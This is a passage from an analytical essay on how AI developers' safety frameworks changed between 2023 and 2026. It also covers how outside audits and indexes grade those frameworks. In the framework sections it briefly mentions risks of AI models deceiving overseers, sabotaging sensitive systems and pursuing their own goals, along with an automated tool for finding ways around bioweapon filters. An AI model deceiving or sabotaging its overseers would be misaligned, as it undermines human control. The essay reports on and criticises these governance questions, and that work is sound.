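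The evidence that bias grows with dependence on the party being judged is less consistent. The Gujarat reforms ended the auditors' financial dependence on the plants, and reporting improved greatly. In laboratory experiments, the prospect of more work from a client made no measurable difference to people's private estimates, and working for one side biased even those paid a flat fee. Financial independence is therefore important for stopping deliberate leniency, but it may not make someone impartial if they still think of themselves as working for the company.

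### People playing an AI race

The experiments so far are about judgement. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tests what people do when they know the risk exactly. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han analysed the choices of 338 paid participants, who played in pairs as rival companies. The winner received 100 points, worth £2. Unsafe moves were faster and earned more points immediately, but they raised the chance of a setback that would wipe out a winner's earnings. Players could see this risk on the screen.

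The researchers varied the maximum risk, which applied to a player who chose unsafe in every round. The table gives a player's expected points, calculated from the paper's formulas, if both players stick to one choice throughout. It also shows how often participants chose unsafe after the first round.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Unsafe choices |
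|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56.4% |

At a maximum risk of 60% or 90%, these payoffs form an assurance game. Two players who both stay safe do far better than two who race, and neither would gain by switching to unsafe in every round. Participants still chose unsafe more than half the time. Distrust alone could explain this result, because racing is still the better reply to a rival who always races.

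The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would influence how often they chose unsafe. Neither prediction held. Unsafe play was more common at 10%, but the researchers added that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference in unsafe play was not statistically significant in the regressions that accounted for nationality and other characteristics.

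The best-known findings came from unplanned analyses. When a player had just chosen safe, an unsafe move by the rival in the same round raised the player's odds of choosing unsafe next time by about 90%. In another analysis that allowed for some pairs being more reckless overall than others, the increase was about 30% and narrowly missed statistical significance. People probably copy a rival's risk-taking, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

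The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. It was clearest after both players had chosen safe, but even then it was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. After choosing unsafe themselves, players who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose unsafe again. The experiment is weak evidence that a developer that falls behind will be the first to drop its promises.

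*Humans Are More Diverse* repeats the game with seven language models as players, in races of two to five. Unsafe play did not rise steadily as the number of competitors grew from three to five, although one might expect it to from the formal models. But language models are a poor substitute for human executives, because they sometimes remembered the rules but lost track of the race or miscalculated their payoffs, and some changed their choices when the researchers presented the same game differently.

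No published experiment appears to have varied people's financial stake and then asked them to judge how dangerous an AI system is. Surveys can't replace such an experiment. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, including safety researchers, academics and people in industry, about their views on AI risk. Differences between such groups would not show that their jobs had biased them, because people also choose jobs that suit their views. A better test would copy the auditor experiment by giving experienced evaluators the same test results and telling half that they work for the developer and half that they work for an insurer.

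### How far this applies to AI companies

Moore's agents became partisan for a few dollars at most, while Anthropic's employees hold shares worth nearly $44 million each on average. The experiments don't show that bias grows in proportion to money, so this comparison doesn't measure the size of the effect. But it does suggest that selling the shares would not be enough to make a safety team neutral about its employer's model.

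Companies make release decisions in groups, which lets colleagues catch one another's mistakes but doesn't reliably make them impartial. Gujarat's auditors worked in teams of four and still filed false reports. Whom the group has to satisfy matters more. Earlier research cited by Moore and colleagues found that people's judgements shift towards the known preferences of those they answer to, and that auditors who felt accountable to the client were more lenient than those who felt accountable to colleagues in their own firm. A safety team is in a worse position to judge impartially if it reports to the executive responsible for the launch than if it reports to someone with no stake in it.

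Developers also argue for their decisions in writing. Critics can check a written argument, but writing it can bias the author. Moore and colleagues suggest that people who have argued for one side more easily remember that side's arguments when they later try to be neutral. A company could reduce this problem by having some people write the case for release and others assess the risk.

Publication helps most when outsiders can check the claims. Auditors in Gujarat sent their reports to a regulator, which considered them so unreliable that it barely reviewed them. The reports improved when someone else repeated the readings. An outside team can rerun a developer's tests if the developer gives it the same model and enough time, but repeating the tests cannot establish whether the remaining risk is "acceptable".

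The rest of the Gujarat system would be harder to copy. Random assignment needs a pool of qualified auditors, and there were 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. Duflo and colleagues also note that assignments may have to last more than a year when auditors need a long time to understand a client, as embedded evaluators probably would. Most importantly, the dirtiest plants cleaned up because the regulator could cut off their electricity. An honest but unfavourable report gives a developer the same reason to change only if someone can impose a comparable penalty.

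## How written definitions of safety have changed

A vague criterion gives self-interest more room, so it matters whether developers' safety frameworks have become vaguer or more precise. The larger developers publish each new version, so outsiders can compare the wording and see what else was happening when it changed. A company can stretch a definition of safety in six places:

- It can choose which harms count. If it stops tracking persuasion, for example, no amount of skill at manipulating people will trigger a safeguard.
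- It can move the threshold, for instance from a model that helps a novice to one that replaces a leading specialist.
- It can change how much proof it needs, from passing a test it fixed in advance to writing an argument that it considers strong.
- It can count total risk or only marginal risk.
- It can require safeguards before training or only before release.
- It can make the decision itself or give someone else the power to make it.

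### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out ascending AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. The company would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models became too capable for its safeguards, according to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes.

The policy also had an escape clause, a provision that lets a company lower its safeguards if a rival proceeds without equivalent ones. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by GovAI researchers Williams and Freund, traces how the clause changed. In version 1.0, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The policy's example was a case where a bad actor's recklessness made a global catastrophe imminent and AI could help with the defence.

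Version 2.0, in October 2024, made the clause much easier to use. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if any frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this seriously endangered the world. The rival no longer had to be malicious. Anthropic had previously justified lowering its safeguards as a way to help stop a disaster, but now argued that doing so would add little to an existing risk. This kind of marginal-risk argument can lead developers to keep lowering their safeguards in response to one another. If Anthropic used the clause, it said it would acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

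In the same version, Anthropic relaxed the rules for testing. It extended the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six and dropped a requirement for a sixfold safety buffer, which was meant to ensure that tests gave a warning well before a model became dangerous. The current edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists these changes in a log at the end.

Anthropic disclosed that it had not met some of the old requirements. It had finished one round of tests three days late, run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Anthropic said it changed the rules because frequent deadlines left less time for thorough testing and nobody could yet predict the right buffer with confidence. Those are legitimate reasons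 to change a rule, but a three-day delay does little to justify doubling the interval between tests.

Version 2.0 was stricter in other ways. It added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research, and it required Anthropic to make a written case that a model was far enough from each threshold. This put the burden of proof on the company, but a written case leaves more to judgement than a fixed test.

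Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. Version 2.1, in March, added a threshold for models that could help moderately well-funded state weapons programmes. It also ended Anthropic's promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. Anthropic explained that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. But the promise would soon have required it to define the tests for ASL-4, because it activated its ASL-3 safeguards that May.

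Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) narrowed the ASL-3 security standard on May 14, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to need it. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, or any insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that amateurs seeking weapons were more likely to get past a model's restrictions than to obtain a stolen copy. Version 2.2 still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

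### Version 3.0

Anthropic removed that language on February 24, 2026. Version 3.0 separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. It will delay a more capable model only under certain conditions that depend on its competitors. The table compares what Anthropic promised to do if it had such a model without the safeguards for it.

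| Situation | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cannot tell how rivals compare | Pause | Pause | No promise to delay |
| A rival is about to pass the threshold without equivalent safeguards | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | May lower its safeguards | No promise to delay |
| Anthropic is clearly in the lead | Pause | Pause | Delay until it can make a strong safety case or loses its lead |
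| All relevant rivals can make a strong safety case | Pause | Pause | Delay until it matches them |

The first row shows the most important difference. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to keep its safeguards if it was unsure about its rivals. Now it must delay only if it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about them, and it admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

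Williams and Freund describe several other changes. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights went from a requirement for a future safety level to an industry recommendation. Radiological and nuclear weapons were removed from the list of risks without explanation, and sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive assets was added.

Anthropic also replaced its two thresholds for AI research with one. The lower of the old thresholds was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Reaching it would have required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. The new threshold, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, is much higher.

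Anthropic made this change two weeks after admitting that the lower threshold was getting hard to rule out, so it removed the requirement just as it was about to matter. However, it had already promised a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and had published one for Opus 4.6, so some of the work continued in these reports.

In exchange for these changes, Anthropic committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The report covers the most capable models Anthropic uses internally as well as those it sells, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic must say when it considers the total risk significant, even if its own contribution is small. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.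 The roadmap lists nonbinding goals, and the company grades its own progress toward them.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the AI research threshold refers to the pace of progress, not to researchers' productivity. A later version gives an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity might achieve much less if, for example, they have to wait for chips.

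Version 3.1 also made it explicit that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit. Version 3.2, later that month, let the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewer. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz points out that the threshold now covers only models that can substitute for scarce human experts, and worries that Anthropic will overlook other routes to such weapons.

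On July 8, version 3.4 narrowed the AI research threshold again. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools kept it at its usual speed. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, even though progress was twice as fast as it would have been without AI. Anthropic explains that the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace might stay steady.

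The August Risk Report assessed Anthropic's models as of July 15, one week after this revision. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied progress at 1.97 times the baseline, against a threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards "not crossed". The result was so close that a small change to the definition or the baseline could determine whether the models had crossed the threshold.

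Anthropic announced on November 10, in an amendment to its share prospectus, that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had published a document stating that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the definition covers progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed. But outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report is compulsory only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, so a finding about the company's overall pace might not trigger that review.

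Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic updated that page on December 2, and version 3.4 was still the current policy.

### The dispute over dropping the pause

Anthropic gave three reasons for version 3.0. First, tests had not produced the clear warnings it had hoped for. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Second, the federal government had done little about AI safety. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the highest levels on its own. Anthropic says it could have defined those levels in a way that was easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's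 purpose.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, thinks the original design was flawed. He argues that a company making a binding promise years ahead knows too little to choose it well, and may later have to do something that makes no one safer. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, if doing so meant very expensive safeguards or a pause.

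Critics object that Anthropic's staff had described the policy as binding. Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, rebuked someone for saying it was unclear when the company would pause, replying that the conditions were "very clear". Hubinger also cited the promise to define in advance the conditions for halting after ASL-3, a promise Anthropic dropped in version 2.1. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

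Hubinger has since replied that he was describing where the policy's lines were, and had not promised that they would never move. The policy always allowed for revision. Habryka thinks the old version was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants the company held accountable for the broken promise. He says that Karnofsky, unlike other employees, had never described the policy to him as a firm commitment.

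Mowshowitz criticizes the new policy for going well beyond the old escape clause. Under version 2.0, Anthropic could lower its safeguards only after a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The new policy allows Anthropic to be the first to do so. Anthropic's own text supports him, because it writes in the current policy that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while less careful developers move ahead, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore changed the rule rather than using its existing exception.

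Williams and Freund were rather negative about Anthropic's revised policy at first, but became more positive after studying the details. They still think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse. A pause would also have shown the world that Anthropic considered the danger serious, in a way that a worrying paragraph in a Risk Report does not. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would actually pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They also value the new reports, particularly for covering models the public cannot use.

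How much was lost therefore depends on what Anthropic would have done under the old policy. For someone who expected it to keep its promise, better reports do little to make up for the loss. Williams and Freund also suggest inexpensive commitments that Anthropic could have added, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain level of capability. The collective action problem does not explain why Anthropic left these out.

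Later events give some support to Karnofsky's point about honesty. In November, Anthropic declared that it had met the AI research threshold. The old policy would have discouraged this declaration because crossing the threshold required a pause, but that requirement had since been dropped.

### OpenAI's framework and mission

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting autonomously. OpenAI rated each from low to critical and could release a model only if every rating was medium or lower once safeguards were in place. *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

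OpenAI's Preparedness Framework no longer tracks persuasion as a risk, because OpenAI says persuasion did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz disagrees in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He quotes OpenAI's original description of the critical level, at which a model could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI has a reasonable case for leaving mild persuasion to other policies, but an ability that strong would surely count as severe.

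OpenAI has since returned to a similar risk because of legal requirements. In May 2026 it published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. The framework includes risk tiers for "harmful manipulation", one of the risks that developers are to assess under the European code of practice. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

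The 2025 version also added a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if rivals release high-risk AI. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) linked the clause to growing competitive pressure to release models quickly. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets conditions for any adjustment. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

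That last condition makes the clause stricter than the one in Anthropic's version 2.0, which set no minimum relative to the competitor. But OpenAI's minimum is low if the competitor has almost no safeguards, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions.

Some of the changes were improvements. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum analysis, welcomes the new emphasis on misaligned models inside the company, which the first version covered in one sentence, and finds the new structure more sensible. The analysis's main complaint is that OpenAI does not say how sure it must be that a safeguard works, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

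OpenAI has also changed its mission statement. In its US tax filing for 2023, the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing for 2024 omits "safely" and the clause about financial return, and gives the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The timing looks bad because OpenAI was then restructuring to attract more investment. But the shorter wording is close to its 2018 charter, and both recent frameworks follow it with a commitment to develop AI safely. A mission statement also has no thresholds or tests, so the removal of "safely" is weaker evidence than a change to the framework.

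### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and has since widened the range of harms the framework covers. In February 2025 it added the risk of models deceiving their overseers, and that September it added harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework.

The February 2025 version also made Google's promises more conditional. Google described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry, and wrote that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar rules. Anthropic took much the same position a year later and attracted far more criticism, probably because it had promised more.

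Google's thresholds are hard to compare with Anthropic's. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that Google listed both of its levels for automating and accelerating AI research as "not reached" for Gemini 4 Argon, a model from autumn 2026. Anthropic declared its own research threshold met that November. Google may be behind in this area, or it may have set a different threshold.

### The changes side by side

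The table sorts the main revisions by how they affect what the company has to do. A change counts as neutral if it mainly clarifies an existing rule.

| Date and version | Stricter | Looser | Neutral | Nearby major release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | | | | |
| Oct 15, 2024 (2.0) | AI research threshold added | Escape clause broadened; tests less frequent; fixed buffer dropped | Safeguards defined by outcome | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a week later |
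| Mar 31, 2025 (2.1) | Threshold for state weapons programmes added | Promise to define the next level's tests dropped | AI research threshold split in two | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, five weeks earlier |
| May 14, 2025 (2.2) | | More insiders excluded from the security standard | | Claude Opus 4, eight days later |
| Feb 24, 2026 (3.0) | Risk Reports and Roadmap; sabotage added | Pause commitment dropped; lower research threshold removed; strongest security now only recommended | | Claude Opus 4.6, earlier that month |
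| Apr 2, 2026 (3.1) | | | Research threshold clarified; freedom to pause stated | Claude Mythos Preview, same month |
| Apr 29, 2026 (3.2) | Trust can request outside review | | | Claude Mythos Preview, same month |
| May 26, 2026 (3.3) | | Threshold for new weapons narrowed | Minor changes in terminology | Claude Mythos 5, in use by mid-July |
| Jul 8, 2026 (3.4) | Redactions must be disclosed | Research threshold narrowed; fewer staff see full reports | Reviewers may divide up a report | Claude Mythos 5, in use by mid-July |
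| **OpenAI** | | | | |
| Apr 15, 2025 | More attention to misalignment in internal use | Persuasion dropped; clause on rivals added | | o3 and o4-mini, the next day |
| May 28, 2026 | Harmful manipulation included for legal purposes | | | GPT-5.5, a month earlier |
| **Google DeepMind** | | | | |
| Feb 4, 2025 | Deceptive models covered | Adoption may depend on rivals | | New Gemini 2.0 models, the next day |
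| Sep 22, 2025 | Harmful manipulation covered | | | Gemini 3, eight weeks later |

Anthropic's revisions have tightened some rules and loosened others, as one would expect from a company that was learning. In 2026, however, it mostly tightened its rules on reporting and review and mostly loosened those on when it must stop or add safeguards. That combination would suit a company under commercial pressure, because publishing a report costs much less than delaying a model.

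Whether a rule was about to bind is more informative than whether a model release was near, because developers now release models so often that almost any revision will fall near one. Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for ASL-4 shortly before it reached ASL-3, and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard days before first applying it. It also replaced a research threshold that it was struggling to rule out, then revised the new one a week before measuring itself against it. Any one of these changes could be an honest repair, but four are harder to explain that way, and they count against Anthropic on the marker of whether a company set its rules before the case arose.

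Anthropic does much better on disclosure. It keeps a public log of its changes, reported its own lapses under version 1.0, and admitted in its prospectus that it had noticed a past acceleration in its research only afterwards. Securities law gives companies strong reasons to disclose such risks to investors, but nothing comparable forced Anthropic to publish the earlier lapses.

Anthropic also applies its standards to rivals fairly evenly. It recommends the same safeguards for every frontier developer, and when it relies on marginal risk, it has to explain how its models compare with those of its competitors. Williams and Freund worry that competitors could use the same argument.

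The power to overrule the company has grown only slightly. The Trust can now demand an outside review, but the reviewer cannot block a release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, normally make the final decision, and the board only has to consult the Trust before changing the policy. The policy led Anthropic to build filters against weapons-related requests, and the company says it met the ASL-3 standard at a reasonable cost, but its record under the policy has not shown that it would accept a large loss for safety.

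OpenAI's record is shorter and more mixed. It changed its list of harms and added its clause on rivals one day before a major release, which was poor timing, but it stated the conditions for using the clause before it needed to use it. Google's additions mostly widen the range of harms covered, though its statement that adoption may depend on rivals could weaken all of them.

### Where conduct departs from the text

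A company can be more careful than its policy requires. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking abilities, although hacking is not one of the main risks in its current policy. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30, 2026, so that safety and security work could keep up. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause but kept the option to do so.

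Non-binding goals can also change what a company does. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic reports that in October, almost three months early, it finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters. The goal was for the system to match or exceed the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses, and Anthropic itself judged whether the system had met that goal.

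Anthropic's policy calls for a "strong argument" from developers at its higher thresholds, but the company and an experienced reviewer can disagree about whether an argument is strong. In its first Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

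A company may also fail to apply safeguards that it has promised and believes are in place. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. Anthropic had not considered those platforms when it wrote its February report, and it later raised its estimate of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". The filters were part of the ASL-3 protections that Anthropic had promised to maintain in every version of its safety policy since May 2025, so nobody could have found the gap by comparing the versions.

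## What outside audits of the promises have found

Comparing policy texts can show that a company has weakened a promise, but not whether it keeps the promises that remain. Outside researchers have tried to check more systematically by turning the promises into criteria and grading each company on them. The three main assessments grade different things: the commitments companies made to the White House in 2023, the text of their safety frameworks, and their safety practices in general.

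### The White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories: seven that signed in July 2023, eight that joined that September, and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, each worded as in the original text. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, not news reports or leaks, showed that it had done what the item describes by the end of 2024.

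Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 marks. The full team of four settled the rest by discussion. They blame much of the disagreement on vague commitments, such as working on "protecting children". Meta got that point for its partnerships with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

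OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). The average was 53%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where ten scored zero and the average was 17%. Counting Palantir's full marks raises that average to 23%, but Palantir received them by default because it doesn't appear to develop frontier models.

Default marks also explain much of the highest average score, 92% for watermarking and tracing AI-generated content. Half of the companies passed automatically because they had no models that produce audio or images. Anthropic was one of them, and without the four items it passed this way, its overall score would be 77%.

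The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, a high score may be weak evidence that the promise changed what a company did.

Large frontier developers seem to score higher regardless of when they signed, partly because membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, helped them earn points for sharing information. Six of the seven July signatories belong to the forum, and those six had the six highest scores. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average.

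### How a company earns a point

One item is whether a company has set up "a robust insider threat detection program" to protect its model weights. Wang and colleagues collected each company's policies, technical reports and blog posts, then used an AI search tool to look for anything they had missed. Each of the two scorers had to support every mark with a source and a quotation.

Anthropic received the point because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentions an insider-risk programme among its security measures. Salesforce sells insider-threat detection, but it received no point because the researchers found no clear sign that it protects its own AI systems this way. OpenAI also received no point because they found no evidence of a programme.

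The insider programme is one of three items on weight security. Anthropic earned points for it and for its cybersecurity practices, but not for limiting access to the weights, so it scored 67% on this commitment. All 30 items count equally in the overall score, so the insider programme added 3.3 percentage points to Anthropic's total.

Anthropic earned that point by describing a programme, which doesn't establish that the programme would catch anyone. A company that kept a better programme secret would score zero, and the researchers accept that complete openness about security could weaken that security. The item also doesn't measure how much a programme covers, so Anthropic would presumably still have earned the point even though it excluded more insiders from its stricter security standard in May 2025.

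### Grades for the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), from the AI risk management non-profit SaferAI, grades twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Its 65 weighted criteria cover four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. A framework scores 10% on a criterion it barely mentions and 50% on one it addresses with a structured approach that has important gaps. Two researchers scored the frameworks, and two others reviewed every score.

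Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. These scores are low partly because the researchers chose an aspirational standard. But a company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' provisions for each criterion would score 54%, so most could improve a great deal by copying their peers.

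The weakest area was risk analysis, where the highest score was OpenAI's 28%. Companies should ideally say how likely a harm can be before they consider the risk unacceptable. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. It scored 10% on this criterion, which was still the highest score of any company. All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

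No company scored above 50% on whether it would halt development when its safeguards fall short. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI scored 50%, although xAI promised only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, so it includes credit for the pause commitment the company has since dropped.

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while the researchers were working. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. When Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework, it also removed a numerical example from its AI research threshold and allowed itself to justify releases by their marginal risk relative to competitors. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification from either company for the weaker wording. They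 contrast this with Anthropic, which explained at length why it had dropped its pause commitment.

The timing of xAI's revision looks particularly bad. Its draft framework set specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded them on hacking tests, and in August it published a final framework without the thresholds. This is a clearer case than any of Anthropic's revisions of a company removing a rule that would have applied to its own model, although a draft is a weaker commitment than a promise already in force.

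SaferAI's grades measure what companies have written, which can differ from what they do. xAI, for example, committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that usually reports them. The criteria also reward a company for having a threshold, even one too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

### The AI Safety Index

The broadest of the three assessments is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The Summer 2026 edition, the fourth, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including testing, current harms and governance. The institute gathered evidence up to June 3, mostly from public documents, and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the areas they knew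 best. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer score (A+ = 4.3) | Summer grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F |
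| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

Existential safety, the weakest area, covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost", and one said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The companies' published texts largely support the panel's finding. The claim about the effect of Anthropic's retreat is harder to establish, because Google and OpenAI had already made their safeguards partly dependent on rivals before it happened. Anthropic's broader escape clause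 came earlier still, but nobody has shown that the others copied it.

Despite this criticism, the panel gave Anthropic's framework a B-, the highest grade it gave any framework, three months after the company dropped the commitment. A grade averaged over many provisions can stay high even when a company removes the provision most likely to cost it money.

The panel also concluded that reassuring statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. Reviewers contrasted the public messages of Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, with Google's record as "largely uncooperative on policy". Elon Musk supported SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill, but his company xAI was silent on most policy questions. OpenAI opposed SB 53, backtracked on Illinois legislation within a month, and had links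 to Leading the Future, a political fundraising group.

Most of these examples concern lobbying. Lobbying is weaker evidence of insincerity than releasing a model in breach of a promise would be, because a company can take safety seriously and still think a particular bill is badly written. OpenAI's support for four Californian bills in September also came too late for the panel to consider.

The findings on testing are more directly about what companies did. Almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay their outside testers, and a similar arrangement made Gujarat's pollution auditors lenient. OpenAI also disclosed that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". If the model was dangerous during that period, the tests would have come too late.

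Eight companies were graded in both of the latest editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. Four received a lower grade in summer than in winter, and only Meta improved. Anthropic had the best score in every area in the winter edition (2025), but OpenAI has since overtaken it on risk assessment. Reuters' *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025) reported that the winter panel had already found companies' practices "far short of emerging global standards".

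The actual decline may be smaller than the drop in grades. OpenAI's summer score was only 0.02 below 2.3, which corresponds to a C+. The institute had also added a reviewer and two indicators, one on safety incidents and one on military use. For the first time, xAI did not answer the survey, so the panel had less to assess. On December 2, 2026, the summer edition was still the latest featured on the Future of Life Institute's website, so the latest grades predate the attack on Hugging Face and the September pledge to slow down.

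### How companies have responded

Few companies have publicly responded to their grades. Mistral, which came last in the index, said that the method penalises open models, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Its customers can download the weights and build in the safety controls they need. Mistral said it is also risky for a handful of companies to decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else.

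This objection is reasonable for indicators designed for companies that run their own models, such as the one on preventing customers from removing safeguards. But it doesn't explain why Mistral has no safety framework. The company promised one at the Seoul summit in 2024 and, as Stelling and colleagues note, has not published it.

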